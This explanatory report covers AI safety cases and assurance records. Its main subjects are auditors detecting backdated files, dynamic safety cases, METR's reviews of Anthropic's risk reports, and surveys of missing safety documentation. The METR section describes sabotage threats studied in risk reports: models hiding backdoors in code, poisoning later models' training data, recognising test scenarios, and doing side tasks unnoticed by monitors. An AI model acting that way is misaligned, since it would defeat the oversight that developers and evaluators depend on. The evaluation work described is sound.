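Neither scale measures how dangerous an AI system is. An ISO auditor could grade a missing signature as minor even if the unsigned release introduced a serious hazard. An author can borrow the grades but should define a finding as major if the case's main claim might be false while the finding remains open. Auditors should also explain each grade in words, because companies sometimes argue more about the label "major" than about the repair.

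### Writing records after the fact

A company that finds a documentation gap has to write something now about events in the past. This is honest as long as the reader can tell when the author wrote the record and what it rests on. For gap G-01, the note might read:

> The lead developer wrote this on 27 November 2026 because the hazard log did not list this filter. The code repository shows that a developer added the filter on 14 October 2025 and that nobody has changed it since. That developer explained its purpose in an interview on 26 November 2026, and we found no written explanation. The filter blocked all 40 test drafts on 25 November 2026. We found no test results from before its release and no record of who approved it. Version 11 of the log, which omits the filter, remains in the archive.

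In this note, the repository record is stronger evidence than the developer's account, because it was made when the change happened, while the developer is remembering something from a year ago. Since the code hasn't changed, the November test is also some evidence that the filter worked last year, provided that server logs show it stayed switched on. The company can't restore the missing approval, but it can approve the filter now, with today's date.

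Auditors follow similar rules for their own files. Under AS 1215, they must close the file within 14 days of releasing their report. After that they may add to it but not delete anything, and every addition needs a date, a name and a reason. The deadline used to be 45 days. The Federal Register (2024) explains that software lets auditors assemble a file faster, and that a shorter deadline leaves less opportunity to alter it improperly.

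The standard also covers work that the file doesn't show. The auditors must demonstrate with other persuasive evidence that they did the work. An oral explanation may clarify written evidence but isn't enough by itself. If the auditors can show that they did the work, they add the missing documentation; otherwise, they must treat the audit itself as possibly deficient. An AI company can apply the same test to a missing safety review. If emails and test files show that the review took place, the company may write it up, but if the only evidence is somebody's memory, it should do the review again.

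### How auditors detect backfilled records

Backfilling becomes deception when somebody passes off a new record as an old one. Britain's Financial Reporting Council, which regulates auditors, inspected two audits by the accounting firm KPMG, including one of the construction company Carillion. The regulator's *Sanctions against KPMG and others in connection with Regenersis & Carillion audits* (2022) reports a tribunal's finding that staff gave the inspectors meeting minutes and working papers as if they dated from the audits, when staff had created them later. KPMG's £20 million fine was cut to £14.4 million because it had reported itself, cooperated and admitted liability. Four people lost their membership of the accountants' institute for seven to ten years.

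The tribunal punished KPMG and its staff for misleading the inspectors. The complaint didn't allege misconduct in the audits themselves. An honestly dated note would have left the firm open to criticism of its files instead.

The FRC opened its investigation in 2018 after KPMG reported itself, and widened it in 2019 after a second report. An auditor who can't rely on self-reporting has to compare each record with traces that its writer doesn't control. The apparent age of a file proves little, since according to City AM's *Junior KPMG auditor ‘should have questioned’ manager’s instructions, tribunal says*, a junior accountant had copied the minutes into an old document. Better traces include the email that circulated the minutes at the time, overnight backups, and the version history on a server that another team runs.

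A record's contents or file history can also suggest that it was backdated. Minutes dated March may mention a model version that the supplier released in June. Twelve monthly reviews may share the same typing error, or may all have appeared on the server within one afternoon. Each sign can have an innocent explanation, such as files being moved to a new server, so the auditor should ask for one before accusing anyone.

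In March 2026, anonymous former customers of Delve, a company that sells software for obtaining security certificates, accused it of fabricating evidence on a large scale. DeepDelver (2026), in *Delve*, describes ready-made minutes of board meetings that never happened, and a public security page that was complete before the customer had done any work. The page listed data recovery exercises the customer had never carried out. Corporate Compliance Insights reports the group's claim that 493 of 494 SOC 2 reports were nearly identical, with the same grammatical errors. Delve disputes the accusations and, according to Inc., attributes the similarities to standard industry templates.

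Templates could explain shared paragraphs and even shared mistakes, but they would not easily explain the group's other charge, that draft reports contained the auditor's conclusions before customers had submitted any evidence. An auditor can check for this by comparing the date of each conclusion with the date of the test behind it. To check that a claimed exercise took place, the auditor can ask for something it must have produced, such as the log of the restored database.

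A company can also make its honest records easier to defend. Software can compute a fingerprint of each file, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character, and send it every night to an outside service that stamps it with the time. The timestamp proves that the file existed in that form on that date, but not that its contents are true.

Backdating can end a career. Bramwell, in *PCAOB Punishes Audit Partner for Altering Workpapers, Thwarting Processes*, reports that the American regulator permanently barred a partner at a small firm who had created, modified and backdated papers before giving them to inspectors. PCAOB's *Enforcement Spotlight* describes similar misconduct at firms that belong to global networks.

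### Which changes reopen which claims

A case can also develop gaps while nobody touches it, because the system or its surroundings have changed. The author should list in advance which changes reopen which claims:

| Change | Claims it reopens | At the email company |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Everything that rests on tests of the model's behaviour | Accuracy and disclosure rates, but not the permissions on the mail server |
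| New tool or permission | The hazard list, and any claim that the system can't do something | Calendar invitations give the agent a second way to send text |
| New users or uses | Scope, staff competence, workload, and comparisons with the old process | The sales team starts using the agent to send offers |
| Incident or near miss | Claims about the control that failed, and others that rest on the same evidence | A leak past the filter also casts doubt on the test that the filter passed |
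| Failed assumption | Every claim above the assumption | Reviewers no longer have time to read each draft |

*Accountable partial understanding* (2026), a paper on securing AI agents, adds two subjects that older cases seldom had to cover: the authority that people delegate to agents, and evidence that AI tools select, summarise or produce. If a language model scored the Polish test, for example, a fault in that model reopens claim 2.3 even though the email agent hasn't changed.

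*Agentic Artifact Creation* (2026), a review of AI agents that produce documents and software, advises that when something changes, the team should first invalidate all the evidence and approvals that depend on it, then recheck only those. A team that repeated every test after every change would discard evidence that was still valid and soon fall behind.

Software can help with the sorting. *Assurance Case Development for Evolving Software Product Lines* (2025) describes a method that marks each part of a case as reuse, recheck or revise. Suppose the email company's supplier replaces the model. Of the 22 hazards with current tests, the author might mark nine "reuse", because their controls are permissions, 12 "recheck", because their tests measured the old model, and one "revise", because the new model can read attached photographs and no claim covers them. The software follows links between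 documents whether or not they matter, so people still have to remove the false alarms. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) summarises an earlier survey by Cârlan and Gallina, which found that such analyses tend to be too pessimistic and that most maintenance is still manual, costly and prone to error.

### Dynamic safety cases

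In a dynamic safety case, software monitors some of these changes. Cârlan and colleagues proposed the idea for frontier AI in 2024. As Lee and colleagues describe it, a management system links claims to the current state of the AI system and helps people revise the case when that state changes. It does this with "Checkable Safety Arguments", which let software test whether parts of the argument still match the AI system, and "Safety Performance Indicators", which are live measurements attached to claims. Cârlan and colleagues demonstrated the management system on a case about cyberattacks.

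At the email company, the software could read the model version from each reply and reopen every accuracy claim as soon as the version changed. It could also track the share of planted drafts that staff catch, and reopen the claim about reviewers if that share fell below a limit. The company has to set that limit in advance and control who can change it, or a team under pressure may lower it instead of investigating.

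Abeywickrama and colleagues worked out the cycle in more detail for robots. One kind of monitor checks assumptions, such as the quality of sensor data, and another tracks a confidence score for each claim. If the score falls below a threshold, such as 0.95, the software reopens the claim. After a change, an impact analysis sorts claims into valid, invalid and uncertain. The team decides which to repair first based on how dangerous a failure would be and how much new evidence would cost. It also decides whether each claim needs a proof, a simulation or a manual review.

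They have built only the part that works before deployment, and the live monitors are still just a design. They tried the finished part on a scenario in which a robot inspects a nuclear store. When the mathematical checks on risk change, the software redraws the argument automatically, but people have to link the other set of checks by hand.

Partial versions already exist elsewhere. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026), a literature review, cites SMIRK, an automotive system that combines a safety case in GSN with a monitor for inputs unlike its training data. It also cites a programme that monitors medical imaging AI across several healthcare facilities, with specialists who review the results and follow them up.

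Live measurement is weakest for rare harms. Suppose the email company sends 2,000 emails a week and claims that fewer than 1 in 10,000 disclose another customer's data. At that limit, it would expect one disclosure every five weeks. If the rate tripled, about 55 per cent of weeks would still pass without one, even if the company noticed every disclosure. One disclosure in a month would also be weak evidence that the limit had been exceeded, because it would be unsurprising at the permitted rate. The company should therefore also measure things it can observe often and that tend to get worse before disclosures increase, such as how long reviewers spend on each draft.

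*CUBICS* (2026), a paper on estimating the performance of machine-learning components, identifies two more limits of monitors. They typically report only whether the system has broken a constraint, not how likely it is to fail. It may also be unclear which conditions apply at a given moment, for example whether light drizzle counts as rain for a driverless car. The email company would have the same trouble with a message half in Polish and half in English. Because monitors check only for known hazards, people still need to reread the argument from time to time.

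### A proposal from aviation

Most of the repairs in this section would be easier if the case's author had decided at the start what evidence to keep. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (Zietsman, 2026) proposes making this a rule. When written, every document that governs an AI system, from a company policy to an agent's written instructions, would state what evidence will show compliance and what makes that evidence sufficient. It would also state when it expires.

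Aviation certification provides the model. Under DO-178C, the standard for airborne software, developers define the evidence they need as part of development and produce it as they build. A companion standard, DO-330, covers the software tools they use. If a tool changes, the developer must requalify it to the extent that an impact analysis finds necessary. If only the tool's environment changes, the developer must show that the new environment is equivalent to the old one. A change matters if it affects the link between the tool's output and the certification objectives, however small it looks. Zietsman wants the same default for AI, so that a relevant change makes a document invalid until the company shows otherwise.

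The expiry condition could be a date, an event or a failed assumption. Zietsman illustrates the last with ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones. Engineers can verify that its neural network matches a table of correct responses, but the table was built on the assumption that sensors are perfect. If they are imperfect, the assurance fails even though the network still matches the table. Zietsman considers failed-assumption conditions less developed than the others, but they suit problems that build up slowly, such as a reviewer's growing workload.

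For the email company's release policy, the statement could be short: "Evidence: every entry in the deployment log has an earlier approval from the operations director. Internal audit checks this monthly. This policy expires on 30 November 2027, or sooner if we replace the deployment tool." Writing this statement takes a few minutes and makes it harder to choose convenient evidence later. It also exposes empty rules, such as Zietsman's example, "review outputs before accepting them", which leaves out what to look for and what to do about a bad output.

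The data behind the proposal are less persuasive. Five language models scored 34 governance files, and none of the files stated when it would expire. Zietsman designed the scoring scheme and acknowledges that using it to find a gap doesn't validate it. The share of files below the pass mark rose from 37 to 94 per cent when Zietsman added two criteria, one of which every file failed, and raised the pass mark to match. Nobody has yet shown that low-scoring files lead to more accidents.

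The EU code of practice requires a Model Report to state foreseeable conditions under which its justification would fail. Zietsman overlooks this requirement in writing that no AI governance instrument puts a comparable burden of proof on the company.

Copying aviation's paperwork doesn't bring aviation's safety record, because aviation software is far more predictable than AI and a regulator checks the evidence before the aircraft flies. Zietsman concedes that a complete document can't make an unpredictable model behave well. The author may also have picked the wrong evidence, so authors need a way to change the evidence they promised, while keeping the old version and the reason for the change on file.

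Under the stricter default, the claims about accuracy would be invalid for about half the year if the supplier updated the model every month and the tests took two weeks. The company could pay for a fixed version, automate the tests, or keep the old model in service until the new one passes.

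## How METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports

METR is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier AI models and their safeguards. Between October 2025 and November 2026, it conducted five reviews of the risk reports in which Anthropic argues that the risk of a catastrophe from its models is low. METR could compare the reports with internal records, and in two cases a published sentence was more reassuring than the records behind it.

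Risk reports have most of the parts of a safety case. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has eight numbered claims about misalignment, or AI behaviour that goes against what the developer intended. Some claims rest on smaller ones, and a list of limitations follows. The report also includes Claude's review of the argument, although Claude belongs to the family of models under assessment.

### How METR grades a claim

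METR picks out the claims that hold up the argument, whether or not Anthropic marked them as important. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the report of February 2026, grades each claim on three dimensions:

- Adequacy of information: does Anthropic explain its evidence clearly, or could it easily clear up an ambiguity by sharing more?
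- Analytical rigour: does the reasoning support the claim, and is Anthropic realistic about how strong that reasoning is?
- Agreement: does METR think that evidence in the report or from elsewhere strongly supports the claim?

Because of the words "or from elsewhere", METR can agree with a claim that Anthropic has argued badly.

METR also rates each objection by severity. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion. A significant issue creates real uncertainty about a claim, but METR doesn't think it affects the key conclusion. A critical issue probably affects the key conclusion. METR grades a claim "sufficient" if it has nothing worse than minor issues. These ratings can be used alongside the five kinds of finding, which show what repair is needed.

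### The pilot and the sabotage report

Anthropic published its first risk report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, on 28 October 2025, as practice for duties it might later take on under its own safety policy. In it, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that the risk of misaligned models contributing substantially to a catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts with METR, which agreed with the conclusion in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

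METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* followed in March 2026 and covered a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had listed eight ways sabotage by the model could lead to disaster, such as hiding backdoors in code or poisoning the training data of later models. METR again agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it had two major objections to the evidence.

One objection was that Anthropic had tested the model's behaviour largely in artificial scenarios without studying in depth whether the model recognised them as tests. METR also knew of some mild misbehaviour that Anthropic's assessment had missed, and suspected there was more. The other was that Anthropic had little evidence of the upper limit of what the model could do by itself. Anthropic relied mainly on a small survey of employees, and METR doubted that this would reliably catch worrying new abilities.

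METR also lowered its rating of one issue from significant to minor after Anthropic shared more results in private correspondence. The issue concerned a scan for training tasks that might reward a model for seeking power. The scan had failed to run on 4 per cent of the tasks, but Anthropic had checked by hand that those tasks didn't look more worrying than the rest.

In another exchange, METR learned of methodological problems with a test of how well Opus 4.6 could carry out a suspicious side task unnoticed. The model was probably worse at this than Anthropic had reported. That made METR slightly less worried about the model but slightly more inclined to expect undetected errors in the other experiments. Auditors can treat any mistake they find as a reason to expect others, even if it made the system look more dangerous than it is.

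METR also found that Anthropic should have stated its assumption that no other AI company uses Claude at scale with poorer safeguards than Anthropic's own. If one did, Anthropic's argument about sabotage inside other AI companies would be much weaker.

### The survey of 16 employees

The review that METR published in May 2026 dealt with a different danger, which is that a model might become able to do research without people. Anthropic's February report claimed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research in any field was very low. The argument had three steps:

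1. Opus 4.6 can't easily do the job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.
2. It is therefore not close to automating AI research fully.
3. AI research is an early proxy for research in other fields, so the risk is low in those too.

Opus 4.6 was already scoring near the top of most of Anthropic's automated tests of this ability, so those tests could no longer measure its limits. Anthropic based the first step mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools and software around it. The lowest answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

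Five of the 16 chose something else. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify their answers, and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. But one of them never answered the question directly. Anthropic thought this person "was clearly answering something different" and counted the reply as a no:

| | Under 50 per cent | Another answer | No direct answer |
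|---|---|---|---|
| Before the follow-up | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| After the follow-up | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| As Anthropic reported it | 16 | 0 | 0 |

The wording of the answers weakened the argument more than the miscount did. An employee who saw a 40 per cent chance would have ticked the same box as one who saw no chance at all. All 16 could therefore have correctly chosen the lowest answer when the true chance was 40 per cent, which is too high to call very low. METR rated this as a significant issue and suggested adding an option such as "under 1 per cent", or letting people enter any percentage.

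METR rated the small sample as only a minor issue. That seems right, because with 160 respondents the lowest answer would still have been "under 50 per cent", and more respondents wouldn't help if they all misjudged the model in the same direction. METR's experience running randomised trials of how AI affects programmers' productivity made it doubt that people answer such questions accurately, especially when employees are guessing how much a model they had barely used could do with better tools.

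The survey's framing may have influenced the answers too. Staff read in the introduction that the survey was one of the main inputs for ruling a higher risk level in or out, and the key question appeared under a heading about abilities "that we don't expect to see". Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in these conversations, but it had only summaries of them. Some of the 11 who gave the lowest answer may also have misread the question, and nobody checked. Anthropic could have avoided this bias by following up with everyone, or with a random sample from each group.

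Even a perfect survey would have left two gaps in the argument. First, Anthropic did not explicitly argue that AI research is an early proxy for other fields, such as research on biological weapons. METR thought this assumption was probably correct but wanted evidence comparing the fields. Second, the argument ruled out only full automation. Progress could still speed up enormously if AI ran every experiment and people just chose the direction.

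These are the grades for four of the five claims that METR assessed, from the updated version of the review:

| Anthropic's claim | Analytical rigour | Adequacy of information | METR's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 is not close to fully automating research in key fields | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| This is enough to consider the risk low for now | Significant issues | Not graded | Uncertain |
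| The risk of a catastrophe from automated research is very low | Significant issues | Sufficient | Agree |
| The risk would also be very low if all developers had similar models and practices | Sufficient | Not graded | Agree |

METR agreed with the report's premise and with its conclusion that the risk was very low, but was unsure whether the conclusion followed from the premise. It accepted the conclusion largely for reasons that weren't in the report. METR's own tests suggested that Opus 4.6 couldn't automate research, and the public had used the model for months without any credible report of it substantially automating a dangerous field. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only the report's evidence. Private material from Anthropic helped, but METR still needed the outside evidence.

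This evidence comes from months of harmless use after Anthropic released the model. It is a good reason to keep the model in service, but it can't justify the decision to release it, because a company can gather such evidence only after release. A risk owner who signs before release needs a case that is strong enough without it.

METR's scale partly hides this weakness. An issue is rated critical only if it threatens the conclusion, so a serious flaw in the report may be rated only "significant" if outside evidence supports the conclusion. METR acknowledges that without such evidence it would have asked for much more information, and would have rated some issues critical if the answers hadn't been good enough. An auditor using this scale could grade each claim twice, first on the evidence in the case, so the author can improve the case, and then on everything the auditor knows, so the risk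 owner can decide what to do now.

### What the updated review changed

METR gave Anthropic two versions of its review on 27 April. The original covers the report as it then stood, while the updated version assumes that Anthropic will make certain corrections. METR removed two issues from the updated version:

- The significant issue about the miscount went because METR expected Anthropic to explain that one person never answered the question directly.
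- A minor issue went because METR expected Anthropic to add the word "modest". The survey had asked about modest improvements to the software around the model, but the report left the word out, which slightly overstated what the answers showed.

In the original version of its review, METR had a significant issue with how Anthropic presented the evidence, but in the updated version it had none. In both versions, METR criticized the survey's answer options, its framing and its respondents' accuracy, and found the report's evidence inadequate. Anthropic could correct what it said about the survey by changing a few words, but it would need a better survey or a different kind of evidence to show that the risk was very low.

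METR recommends reading the original version of its review, because it assesses the report as METR received it. A reader who saw only the updated version might think that Anthropic had presented its evidence well from the start. The updated version also credits Anthropic with a fix it had not yet published. METR promised a further review if the published changes differed in a way that affected its opinion, but an auditor who keeps a gap register should leave such a gap open until someone has read the corrected text.

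### The August report, in public and in private

After the previous report, Anthropic updated its threshold for automated AI research. By August, the question had changed from whether AI could replace researchers to how much it was speeding them up. The update, which METR's criticism may or may not have prompted, moved the discussion closer to the danger METR had described in May.

In the public version of the report, Anthropic wrote that AI had considerably increased the pace of its research but had not yet doubled it. METR also read a private version, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on METR's findings, describes how the two differed. Anthropic's central estimate was a speed-up of just below two, which it thought more likely to be too high than too low. But in the private version, Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".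 From figures in the same document, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Anthropic could defend the public sentence because its best guess, 1.97, was below two. But nobody can measure research speed precisely enough for a difference of 0.03 to mean anything. The public version omitted the private version's acknowledgment that the answer could fall on either side of two. As with the miscounted survey answer, the missing doubt would have made the risk look greater. Two examples don't prove a habit or an intention, but they suggest a useful check. For every headline claim in a published case, the auditor can ask for the matching sentence in the internal version and compare how much uncertainty each expresses.

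Anthropic's safety policy has an early warning threshold for AI-driven acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. These two views are consistent because an early warning should come while the risk is still low.

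Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further, saying that Anthropic appeared to have already crossed its "dramatic acceleration" threshold (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

### Measuring the speed-up

METR published a longer investigation, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on the same day as its November review. METR staff worked on it at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks and used around 15 interviews and internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use.

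Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times the old rate. The main public evidence is a combined score from many benchmarks, which rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. The 95 per cent interval for that ratio runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but as Brinsa notes, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

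Including other developers' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two explanations METR offered for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are.

Access to unreleased models mattered here. With public models alone, a reader could explain the data as a single jump followed by progress at the old rate. According to Mowshowitz, adding the recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and made that explanation hard to defend.

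METR also attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI, but this was a subjective judgement, and Anthropic's staff didn't agree on the share. In informal polls, employees said the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still wait weeks for a training run, so the company may speed up much less than its individual researchers do. The 16 people in the February survey had a similar problem, because they judged a company-wide risk from their own experience of a model.

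### From a veto to a right to redact

METR's access improved over the year. Anthropic also gave up some of its control over what METR could publish, though not steadily.

For the May review, Anthropic could redact sensitive information and veto publication. METR described this as part of a pilot and wanted future companies to have only the right to redact. In September, METR (2026) summarized its tests of another model, Claude Mythos 5.1, for Anthropic's system card. Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved it.

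On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, reports that the team's six members could use nearly the same internal tools and systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and that Anthropic had no veto over their risk analyses. Five days after the announcement, METR published a review, but it was done under the old terms because Anthropic had engaged the reviewers before the announcement. In that review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their work relatively lightweight because they based it solely on Anthropic's internal report.

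| METR's work in 2026 | Main material | Anthropic's power over the text | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| May: automated research | Report, private supplement, correspondence | Redaction and veto | No redactions |
| 1 September: Claude Mythos 5.1 | Benchmark scores, questionnaire, one interview, METR's own tests | Review and editing | METR approved the final text |
| 20 October: misalignment | Internal version of the August report | Redaction and veto | No redactions, minor changes of wording |
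| 5 November: automated research and acceleration | Extensive internal data and interviews | Redaction | Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative about acceleration |

A veto can distort the public record even if the company never uses it, because a reviewer who wants to publish has a reason to soften the criticism. Readers also see only the reviews that the company allowed. In May, METR had some protection because Anthropic let it say publicly throughout the process that a review was under way, so people could have asked why if the review had never appeared. An evaluator who can't avoid a veto should at least get written permission to say that a review is under way.

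The table also shows that the number of redactions is a poor measure of openness. Anthropic made no redactions when METR had seen relatively little, but made many when it had seen much more. Despite the redactions, readers of the November review learned more about Anthropic's rate of progress than they would have from an unredacted review of a public report.

Payment was less of a problem, because METR is funded by donations and took no money from Anthropic for the acceleration work. It did accept free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data. Anthropic also holds that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. The auditors due under the White House accord will be in a different position if the companies that hire them also pay them.

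An unpaid evaluator still depends on the company. Anthropic chooses whom to admit, could decline requests for data, and decides whether to invite the same people back. One remedy is for someone other than management to commission the review. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, had the authority to request an external review of the August report but hadn't done so.

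Reading records is also no substitute for testing a system. Brinsa points out that METR neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models during the acceleration study. In separate work, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

### What redaction protects and what it costs

In March, METR reviewed the redactions in the sabotage report. It considered how much Anthropic had removed, whether the stated reasons were right, whether the company's interest in secrecy outweighed the public's interest in knowing, and whether the missing text mattered to any of METR's disagreements. Anthropic had labelled four of the five redactions as protecting intellectual property, but one of those four contained only commercially sensitive information. METR judged that publishing any of the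 five passages would have harmed Anthropic somewhat without helping the public much, though it thought part of one passage could have been released with little harm.

The November redactions are much harder to accept when judged by whether the missing text matters. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but not most of the evidence it had found most informative. It added a table showing which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but the table was limited because some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered.

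There is a serious case for secrecy, because some safety information would help people misuse models, and details of training and computing power are worth a lot to competitors. Anthropic said the November redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. If AI progress is already too fast to manage safely, publishing how one company doubled its pace could make matters worse. Companies would also be unlikely to let outsiders see such material if they couldn't stop its publication. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them on these grounds.

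The safety and commercial reasons for redaction apply to the same facts, so a reader can't tell which one led to a particular redaction, or whether Anthropic would have hidden a fact merely because it was embarrassing. METR recorded Anthropic's explanation without endorsing it, and wrote that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

That reliance matters most where the evidence is ambiguous. METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own staff and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Readers must therefore trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty. Someone who uses only the public benchmark analysis can't rule out a speed-up as low as 1.1, and must rely on METR for any firmer conclusion.

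People who repeat the finding also tend to leave out the uncertainty. In its story's summary line, AP (2026) wrote that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, without mentioning the range or the restriction to well-specified tasks.

Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity, had warned about this in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* six weeks before the assessment appeared. Cotra argued that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible so other scientists can form their own views. Publication also lets AI companies learn from one another's safety work, which they can rarely share in private, and lets outsiders judge the evaluators. Without it, a company could pick a friendly evaluator and nobody would notice.

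Some of this is possible without publishing trade secrets. A second evaluator could read the same evidence and report whether it reached the same conclusion. Anthropic could release the figures after a year or two, when they would be less useful to competitors. Mowshowitz would like Congress to subpoena the full assessment. At a minimum, each redaction should come with a specific reason that the evaluator has checked, as in March. The evaluator should also state which conclusions would be weaker without the hidden evidence.

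Cotra also doubts the value of reviewing safety cases at all. Cotra considers AI companies' claims about losing control of their models too vague to verify and the science too young, and therefore thinks evaluators should spend less effort checking claims and more producing new evidence. METR's work partly supports this view, because the public learned more from the acceleration study than it could have from a line-by-line reading of the August report. But METR found the miscounted answer in the February report only because Anthropic had made a claim precise enough to be proved wrong. An evaluator with limited time might check the few claims that are that precise and investigate the vague ones from scratch.

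## How common the gaps are and whether writing cases helps

METR studied one company in depth. To learn how common gaps are, researchers must study many organisations, and they can usually count only what those organisations publish or keep on file. A missing document may mean that nobody did the work, or that somebody did it but never recorded or released the result.

### Safety documents for NHS software

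The firmest figures come from the NHS in England, where the law requires safety cases and public bodies have to answer questions about them. Each digital tool needs two, one from its manufacturer and one from the organisation that uses it. Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, sent freedom of information requests to 239 hospital trusts, ambulance trusts and regional planning boards, and 204 replied. Of these, 178 reported a total of 14,747 tools in use, counting a product once for every organisation that used it. The tools include all kinds of software, not just AI.

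| | User's own case on file | No case from the user |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer's case on file | 17.3% | 8.7% |
| No manufacturer's case on file | 4.6% | 70.1% |

The percentages add up to slightly more than 100 because not every organisation answered every question. For the same reason, the study's headline figure of more than 10,000 tools without any documented assurance is an extrapolation. The organisations that gave full answers reported 5,982 such tools out of 8,536.

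Organisations had written their own case for about two thirds of the tools for which they held the manufacturer's case, but for only about 6 per cent of the other tools. Perhaps careful buyers do both, or perhaps the manufacturer's case gives the hospital something to start from. Either way, buying is a good moment to ask for the manufacturer's case. One NHS body told the researchers that it didn't request the manufacturer's case when it bought software and didn't record the case if the supplier sent one.

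At that organisation, some of the missing cases may be in somebody's inbox, which would be a documentation gap. Another organisation reported that some suppliers had no safety documents to give when it asked. The survey's table counts both in the same cell. But a hospital that can't find the manufacturer's case can't use it either, so its staff may not know which hazards the manufacturer expected them to control.

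The count of tools is also unreliable. Hospital trusts reported anywhere from 3 to 1,115 tools, and one organisation thought the standards covered only its five core patient record systems. A narrow definition probably leaves out the tools least likely to have a safety case and makes the organisation look better. However, later NHS guidance limited the standards to products that affect patients' care in or near real time, so a trust that listed everything may have included software that needs no case under that guidance. Oskrochi and colleagues believe the true gap is wider than they measured, which is plausible, but their data can't show whether it is.

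Thirteen organisations had both cases for every tool, and the largest of them used 50 tools. Organisations with more tools generally had full assurance for a smaller share of them, which is why the typical organisation had it for 25.6 per cent of its tools, but only 17.3 per cent of all tools together had it.

The researchers didn't read the safety cases, so even the 17.3 per cent includes weak ones. They know of barely adapted templates and of cases that one organisation copied whole from another. Copying defeats the purpose of a clinical safety case, which is to explain why a technology is acceptably safe in a particular clinical setting (*Assuring safe artificial intelligence in critical ambulance service response*). The clinical safety officers who approve these documents typically have only 9 to 12 hours of training for the role.

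### What AI companies publish

Surveys of AI companies depend much more on what the companies choose to release. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 widely used AI agents as they stood at the end of 2025. The team looked for 45 pieces of information about each agent and found nothing public for 227 of the 1,350 entries. The blanks included more than half of the entries on safety, evaluation and social impact (135 of 240).

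The team wrote "none found" when a search turned up nothing and "none" only when it could confirm that something didn't exist. It didn't test the agents. Companies had four weeks to correct their entries, but the team received substantive comments on only 4 of the 30 agents. For many of the "none found" entries, developers may therefore have done the work and kept it private.

The researchers found a compliance standard, such as SOC 2 or ISO 27001, for 25 of the agents, but internal safety results for only five. HubSpot, which sells agents for sales and customer service, reports that its agents went through penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a system, but it doesn't publish the method or the findings. A business customer could ask for the test report under a confidentiality agreement, and the report might be excellent, but from the public statement an author can cite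 only that a test took place.

Four agents, including HubSpot's, can run without supervision but had no documented way to stop them. A customer can start an agent in a trial account and try to stop it, which would show whether the product lacks a stop control or the manual just omits it.

Scores for transparency about the underlying models fell sharply in 2025, but changes in how they were produced may explain part of the drop. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators and reported an average of 40, down from 58 the year before. The researchers had rewritten the indicators and added new companies, including xAI, which scored 14. They also had to collect the information themselves for six of the 13 companies, whereas in 2024 every company had submitted its own report, often disclosing new information. Companies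 that prepare their own reports tend to score much higher.

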